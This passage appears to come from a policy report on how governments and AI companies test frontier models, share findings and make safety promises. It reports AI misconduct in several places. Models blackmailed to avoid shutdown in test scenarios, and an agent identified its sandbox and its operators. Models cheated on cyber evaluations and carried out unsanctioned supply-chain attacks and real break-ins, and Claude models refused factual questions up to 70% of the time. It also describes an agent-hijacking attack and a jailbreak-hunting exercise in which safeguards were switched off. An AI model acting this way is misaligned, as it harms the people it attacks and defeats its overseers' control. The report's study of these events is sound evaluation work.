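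The team found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It later combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants text that the AI mistakes for instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where they had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

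This is OpenAI's account, though NIST endorsed it at the time in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). It is good evidence that government testers can find things that a well-resourced company has missed. It is weaker evidence for testing before release, because customers were already using ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found the flaws. Early access helped the testers, but so did having time to return to a result that had looked harmless. Reports of software flaws are also easy for a company to accept, because it can fix the flaws and keep selling the product. A finding that a model is too dangerous to release would put much more strain on the company's relationship with government testers.

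### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it deals with protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 covers testing new models. The full text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the system. The NSA handles electronic spying and codebreaking, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. All three agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but Commerce did not lead the work.

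The agencies' first task was to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the test used on its model.

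Their second task was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

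The executive order counts the 30-day window for government access back from a model's release to partners, which may come much earlier than its public release. Many news reports instead describe the window as 30 days before public release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), for instance, refers to a month of "pre-publication access". If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 June and to everyone on 1 August, the government's access could begin on 2 May under the order. Under the common misreading, it would begin on 2 July, a month after the banks and power companies received the model. The distinction matters most for models such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners and never released to the public.

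The order also sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer much less access and still take part. The full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is about as long as the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most outside evaluations.

Section 3 ends with a statement that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The government therefore cannot use the section to stop a release, even of a model that the NSA has designated. The order does not specify what should happen if a test goes badly. Presumably officials and the developer would talk and agree on who should get the model first.

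### The framework that the White House kept private

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official who announced this did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems.

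The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the framework itself is not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to release it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials briefed invited companies on the framework on 4 August and that other companies did not know what was in it. Outsiders could not tell which organisations might count as trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one. The order does not require the White House to publish the framework, and on 10 September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished.

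In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records, to request the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the process. It sued four government bodies on 1 September to enforce the request. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials now decide whose models reach the market and who may use them, with no check from Congress or the public.

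The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Arguments over secrecy

The government has sound reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Publishing a hard test of hacking ability would show which attacks the NSA considers difficult, and might reveal flaws that only the NSA knows about. Published questions may also leak into training data. If the threshold were public, a developer that wanted to avoid designation could aim for a score just below it. Companies would be reluctant to hand over an unreleased model if rivals could learn about it through a records request.

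These reasons apply to the questions, the thresholds and companies' technical secrets, but much less to the rest of the framework, such as who may take part, how an organisation becomes a trusted partner, how long reviews last and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Publishing those rules would give a foreign hacker little help. The administration's decision not to classify the framework also weakens the national-security case for withholding all of it, although officials may have other grounds, such as promises of confidentiality to the companies.

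The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmarks should be classified but criticises the process around them. Its main objection is that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert can catch an error. A test that is too easy, for example, might flag harmless models, and testers who elicit a model's abilities poorly might miss a dangerous one. It also objects that the government has published no criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether officials chose an organisation because it runs important infrastructure or for some other reason.

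The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money because their outside work is restricted. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on each partner's function.

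This would add time to a review that lasts 30 days at most, though the research centres could assess the tests in advance. The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. Several work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is poor. Even so, a second group of experts with access to the classified material could catch technical mistakes without disclosing anything secret.

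### How UK AISI tests a model

UK AISI has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. Like CAISI, it works through voluntary arrangements with companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Cohere and, since May 2026, Microsoft. It covers a wider range of subjects than the American order. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists studies of cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, persuasion, sabotage of safety research and attempts to get past the monitors that companies run on their own AI agents.

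For capability tests, UK AISI uses question sets, short hacking exercises and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Its staff test safeguards by attacking them. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI began working on its safeguards in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards on many different biological requests.

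OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for dangerous requests. It could also turn off individual protections so that testers could attack the others separately, and it suspended the system that would normally ban them. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

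UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI retrained some classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies and closed gaps that had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Because this work began before the two launches, it is better evidence for pre-release testing than the ChatGPT Agent flaws are.

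Like private evaluators, the institute has trouble making tests that work as intended. It reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier experiment, it put an open-source AI agent in a sandbox and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was, but the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. UK AISI has also caused the kind of harm it exists to prevent. In the cyber testing incident it disclosed in August, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute changed its procedures, but in October it said that some of the work on securing its tests remained.

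### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its launch and the planned release of its weights. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes ran only some of their cyber evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

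The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. A model gets a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. The last and most serious is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any command on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

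The second test was The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company with about 20 computers on four connected networks. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest US models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best US models finished it in six and seven of theirs.

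The institutes also put models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a statistical method that allows for some tasks being harder than others. A difference of d points between two models multiplies the odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400).

The scale works like chess ratings. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the same task about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's position on the scale was less certain than the other models' because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

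Both tests support the main conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models. Its one success in ten attempts is harder to interpret, because with so few attempts the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes took the success to mean that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm, and contained a route its designers had deliberately put there.

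The comparison with US models measures ability more than what a criminal could do with each product. The institutes tested the US models with their outer safeguards turned off, but the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Kimi K3 may therefore have been more useful to someone without access to an unrestricted US model, despite its lower score.

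### Washington's request to hold models back from Britain

In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first US agreements that summer, the American institute planned to work with its British partner to give the companies feedback on safety, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

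In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior US official's reason: "Because they’re American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners got access.

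Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to extend access to others, including foreign partners. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had not had access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request covered these models too.

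The American argument is reasonable if a model can find serious flaws in software that American hospitals and banks use. Each extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal the model or its findings, and UK AISI had disclosed a serious failure in its own testing the month before. A short delay would also give US defenders a head start. However, Britain uses much of the same software and has the same need to fix it. If UK AISI gets a model after its launch, it can still warn the public, but it cannot help the developer fix problems before release.

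A second government tester is valuable because it may look for different things. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on the summer's break-ins. On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra went on sale, UK AISI published simulations in which the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results can be right, since the scenarios differed, but OpenAI's alone would have given too favourable a picture.

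The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If the report is correct, the British institute lost and regained a central part of its work within weeks, without any change in either country's law.

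### What government testers cannot do

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a model's release or make a company hand the model over. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly or if reviews are too short to find the risks. It also notes that agencies holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be attractive targets for attackers.

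The US government as a whole has more influence than its testers do. It signed an order disclaiming any licensing power and, within two weeks, barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). In July it was deciding which organisations could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, according to a CNBC report reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

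Companies may find such requests hard to refuse. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Other developers could reasonably wonder what might happen if they also refused a request. Such pressure can delay a dangerous model, but it gives the public less assurance than a written rule would, because officials can apply it to one company and not another without explaining why.

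The tests also leave out many risks. The executive order covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model. CAISI also looks at biological and chemical weapons, and its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". That wording fits dangers that a test can already show better than the possibility that a future model might deceive its developers, which UK AISI does study.

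The agreements don't cover every developer. CAISI's announcements name five American companies, but not Meta or Amazon, which both made the White House commitments in 2023. Chinese developers have no agreements with either institute, so testers usually see their models when everyone else does. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that government testers find in an unreleased American model could be available for anyone to download within a year, and finding it early would mainly give defenders time to prepare.

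## How companies, universities and government share findings and access

Defenders can use a head start only if they learn what testers found. System cards come out at launch and leave out details that would help an attacker, so defenders get much of this information in other ways. Developers warn each other about jailbreaks, academics report flaws they find in public products, and a few chosen companies get early access to a powerful hacking model.

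### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that these would not interrupt the tests.

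OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They were generally easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini, though in one scenario the gap with o3 disappeared once OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes. On factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers.

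Anthropic's results were less favorable to some of OpenAI's models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users plan attacks and make explosives, usually after only a direct request, although the test's standing instructions encouraged them to comply. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly. But in a scenario where models could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, o3 attempted it in 9% of runs, and every model from both companies did so at least sometimes.

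These results are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI tested how Claude handled conflicting instructions by replaying conversations in which people had attacked OpenAI's own models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of attacks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that succeeded against the first model, that model will fail every time and the second will fail 10% of the time. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios had the opposite slant, because Anthropic had designed them around Claude's known tendencies.

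There is little evidence that the exercise changed any product. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its existing priorities and that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier in August, did better on several of them, but it did not credit the exercise with those improvements. The clearest gain was that each company published a competitor's test results on its own models. But customers were already using all six models, so the exercise could not have stopped a bad release. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that competition law may discourage companies from testing each other's unreleased models.

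### What passes through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, runs a more regular channel. In March 2025 its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into models, and worrying capabilities such as skill at cyberattacks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's list of jailbreaks to improve its filters or tests, but not to build a more attractive product.

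The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum says this has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it doesn't name a model, a flaw or a fix, so outsiders can't verify the claim. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public either, and it is unclear how the Forum would enforce it.

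In November 2026 the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on the scale security teams use for software flaws. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If companies adopt the scale, they should find it easier to act on each other's warnings.

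Neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member of the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring how to share with governments. It also worries that members would share less if doing so triggered a legal duty to report an incident. That worry is reasonable for near misses, but companies could also use it to justify keeping serious incidents among themselves.

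### Why rivals share some risks and not others

Companies have good commercial reasons to share jailbreaks. A trick that works on one chatbot often works on another, a public scandal hurts the whole industry, and no company loses customers by helping a rival block bomb-making requests. They have less reason to share the discovery of a surprising new capability, because it may reveal how a company trained its next model or when it plans to release it, and a rival could profit from knowing either.

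The companies also share an interest in stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect it. They have been more cautious about responding together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, as testifying that members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of concerns about antitrust (competition) law.

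Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Sharing jailbreaks does not restrict what anyone sells, but an agreement by three developers to hold back their next models for three months would, and a court might treat it like an agreement to limit output. Arguing that the delay would make the public safer may not help, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price.

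Much of the caution comes from uncertainty about what antitrust law allows. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and getting an official opinion on a particular plan can take months. As Lawfare argues, the perception of risk alone can deter cautious companies. But companies may overstate how much the law restricts them, since it's a more respectable reason not to share than rivalry. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without any antitrust exemption.

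Four consumers sued within days, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The suit may fail, but company lawyers can now cite it when they advise against a meeting.

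A July 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would provide some protection by exempting companies that share information about listed dangers, including weapons, loss of control over AI and distillation by hostile states. It would also let companies agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first notified the Justice Department. They would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The department could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall danger.

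The bill requires companies to give notice of a delay but not to get approval for it, and it would keep those notices from the public. Companies could therefore agree to hold back their models without customers or smaller competitors finding out why. Critics think that large developers would use an exemption to protect their position. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Just Security's article makes the case for the bill, but the people who wrote it helped develop the proposal behind the bill.

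Guidance from the agencies would be a more modest step. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many thought guidance would help. Guidance would probably be enough to let companies share jailbreaks and signs of distillation. It would do less to protect agreements to delay a model, because private plaintiffs such as the four consumers could still sue.

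### What universities contribute

Academics build many of the tests that companies and governments use. The American institute used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from Stanford, in its work on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Companies also hire academics as red-teamers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, more than 50 outside experts tried to find its faults. One of them, Andrew White, then a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, examined whether it could help someone design and obtain a toxic chemical. OpenAI trained the model to refuse many of the dangerous requests the experts had tried, and its system card showed some of the model's answers before and after that training.

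Red-teamers can test an unreleased model, but they usually work under a confidentiality agreement and on questions the company cares about. Researchers who choose their own questions mostly have to use public products. Research access programmes typically make this cheaper without giving researchers deeper access to the models. OpenAI's programme, for example, has offered up to $1,000 in credit for its public models. That pays for many short prompts, but not for the long tasks on which the strongest models are now most interesting to study.

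Companies have some reason to be cautious with universities. Academics need to publish, students come and go, and few departments could protect a helpful-only model from a determined thief. Academics also have little to bargain with, since a company can release a model without their approval and get outside testing from METR or a government institute.

Through NIST's consortium, universities work with developers on guidelines and ways of measuring AI. It started in February 2024 with more than 200 members from companies, universities and civil society. Membership doesn't entitle a university to test an unreleased model, and it is hard to trace any particular release decision to the consortium's work. The government also sets the consortium's direction. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new agreement for members had dropped references to AI safety and fairness and added a request to reduce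 "ideological bias".

Public access can still produce findings that change a product. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and elsewhere, showed how to extract hidden details of a model through its programming interface. The last step in a language model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

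z = Wh,

where W is a fixed table of numbers inside the model. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but because every set of scores comes from only d numbers, the scores can vary in at most d independent ways. The researchers collected the scores for many prompts and counted the independent directions. This revealed d, which the companies had kept secret. For less than $20 they also recovered W, up to a mathematical transformation, for two of OpenAI's smaller models.

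The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The changes also made the models harder for other researchers, including academics, to study, because the attack relied on log-probabilities, which are useful for finding rare behaviour.

### Bans, lawsuits and safe harbours

A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon has to ask it, and the company's terms of service usually forbid that. The company's systems can't easily distinguish the researcher from a criminal, so they may close the account. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen lost access to Midjourney, an image generator, after showing that it could reproduce scenes from films. A doctoral student whose account is closed could lose months of work.

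Legal claims against researchers are rarer but more frightening. A company might sue for breach of contract, or argue that bypassing its safeguards broke a law against computer misuse or circumventing copyright protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. But companies can still sue, and a study of whether a model gives biased or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

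*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues, proposed two protections for researchers who test AI systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow set rules, such as avoiding harm to other users, reporting a flaw privately and giving the company time to fix it before publishing. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. The company could let a university or another independent body vet researchers in advance, and let suspended researchers appeal.

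Vetting is needed because criminals would otherwise claim to be researchers. But it gives whoever does it power over who can study a model, so the company should not do it itself. The company can also withdraw a voluntary safe harbour after an embarrassing paper, which would be harder if the safe harbour were written into law.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving selected outsiders early access to a powerful model. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which let companies and open-source projects use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. It started with about 50 partners, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that around 150 more organisations joined later. Todd reports that Anthropic merged Glasswing with another access programme in October and created three tiers (*Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still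 the Hard Part*).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, and concluded that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and fixing them. By then Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 97 (6%).

The gap between findings and fixes later widened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received from Anthropic's scanner. VulnCheck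 sells security products, but its main figures come from Anthropic's own record.

These numbers probably understate what the project has achieved. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the public record covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Those repairs may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders can't count them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

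### Patching first and the advantage of being chosen

The argument for early access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get comparable models. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at cyberattacks, so attackers could have expected to download a model comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. A flaw fixed by then would be of little use against anyone who had installed the fix. As far as the public record shows, open-source maintainers used little of that time for repairs.

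A head start also depends on what other developers release. If Anthropic restricts a model while a rival sells an equally capable one, attackers can use or distil the rival's model. Just Security argues that restricted releases may therefore work only if companies coordinate them, and that kind of agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk.

Early access to a model gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. A security company can improve its products before rivals have seen the model, and a software maker can fix flaws before customers find them. How much this matters depends on who else benefits. A repair to a web browser or an operating system protects millions of people, including customers of the companies that were left out, while a bank that uses early access to test its private systems mostly helps itself. This is a good argument for giving priority to makers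 of widely used software, even when they are large.

Unclear selection rules are harder to defend. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members, and the June 2026 executive order lets developers choose trusted partners with the government's help. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that keeping the government's framework private favours the large companies that have read it, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Open-source developers maintain much of the software that early access is supposed to protect.

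The same order gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. That could spare maintainers some duplicate and mistaken reports, especially now that several companies have models that can find flaws. It could also help small hospitals and utilities that have no staff to run a hacking model but can install a patch.

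The order does not require the clearinghouse to publish how many flaws it gets fixed, so the public may be unable to judge its results. The order also doesn't direct any money to the people who write the fixes. It calls for officials to look for grant funds for "advanced AI vulnerability detection", but Anthropic says detection is no longer the bottleneck.

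## Voluntary promises and legal duties

For most of the time since 2023, AI companies tested their models and let outsiders examine them because they had promised to or because it suited them. Researchers have since compared some of those promises with what the companies published. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these promises into legal duties, though none requires companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

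### How companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, the last of them Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. The indicators include whether the company did external red-teaming and whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if the researchers found one of its own documents showing that it had done what the indicator described.

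The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher, but six of the seven original signatories were Forum members, so it is hard to tell whether membership, early signing or having more safety staff explains the higher scores.

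The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. Some of the zeros have innocent explanations. Describing defences in detail may help thieves, and some of the signatories mostly don't develop their own models, so they have few weights to guard.

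A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. A company that did everything on the list but published evidence for only 16 of the 30 indicators would score 53%, the same as a company that did only those 16 things and published evidence for all of them. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. The method can also be too generous, because a yes-or-no indicator gives the same point for an afternoon of red-teaming as for three months of it.

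The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had already used outside red-teamers on GPT-4 before the commitments existed, so it would probably have earned its point for external red-teaming without them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did about each part of it and what they changed. Without such reports, a score of 53% is better evidence of how well the companies disclosed what they did than of what they did.

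### Late and missing system cards

The promise to publish safety reports is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a report has been published. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the release "experimental", and it published a short report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In July xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card and published one about six weeks later. In the meantime its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

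OpenAI's explanation is the best of the three, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, and GPT-4.1 probably wasn't one. Google's explanation is weaker, because the public could already use the model and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. xAI may well have run good tests, but for six weeks nobody outside the company could judge them.

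Compliance with the 2024 Seoul commitments is harder to score, because each company writes its own framework and sets the thresholds it promises to respect. A company can keep its promise to publish a framework even if the framework is poor, and the median framework in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored 18%. Companies can also loosen their frameworks, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic did in February 2026. Both cited competitors who might not show the same restraint.

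That reasoning does not fit easily with the Seoul promise to stop if a model's risks exceed the company's thresholds. The promise has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But a company could technically keep it by setting the threshold for intolerable risk so high that it never expects a model to reach it.

### Three new pledges in ten weeks

Companies made more promises in the autumn of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed an accord with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee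 to read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The text leaves open the possibility that the steps will later become law. Most current outside evaluations test models, so an auditor who tests whether a company's controls work would add something. How much it adds depends on who picks the auditor, what the auditor can see and whether the public can read the result.

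The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. It also commits them to supporting evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites an evaluator for a week before some of its launches could fairly argue that it doesn't have to change anything.

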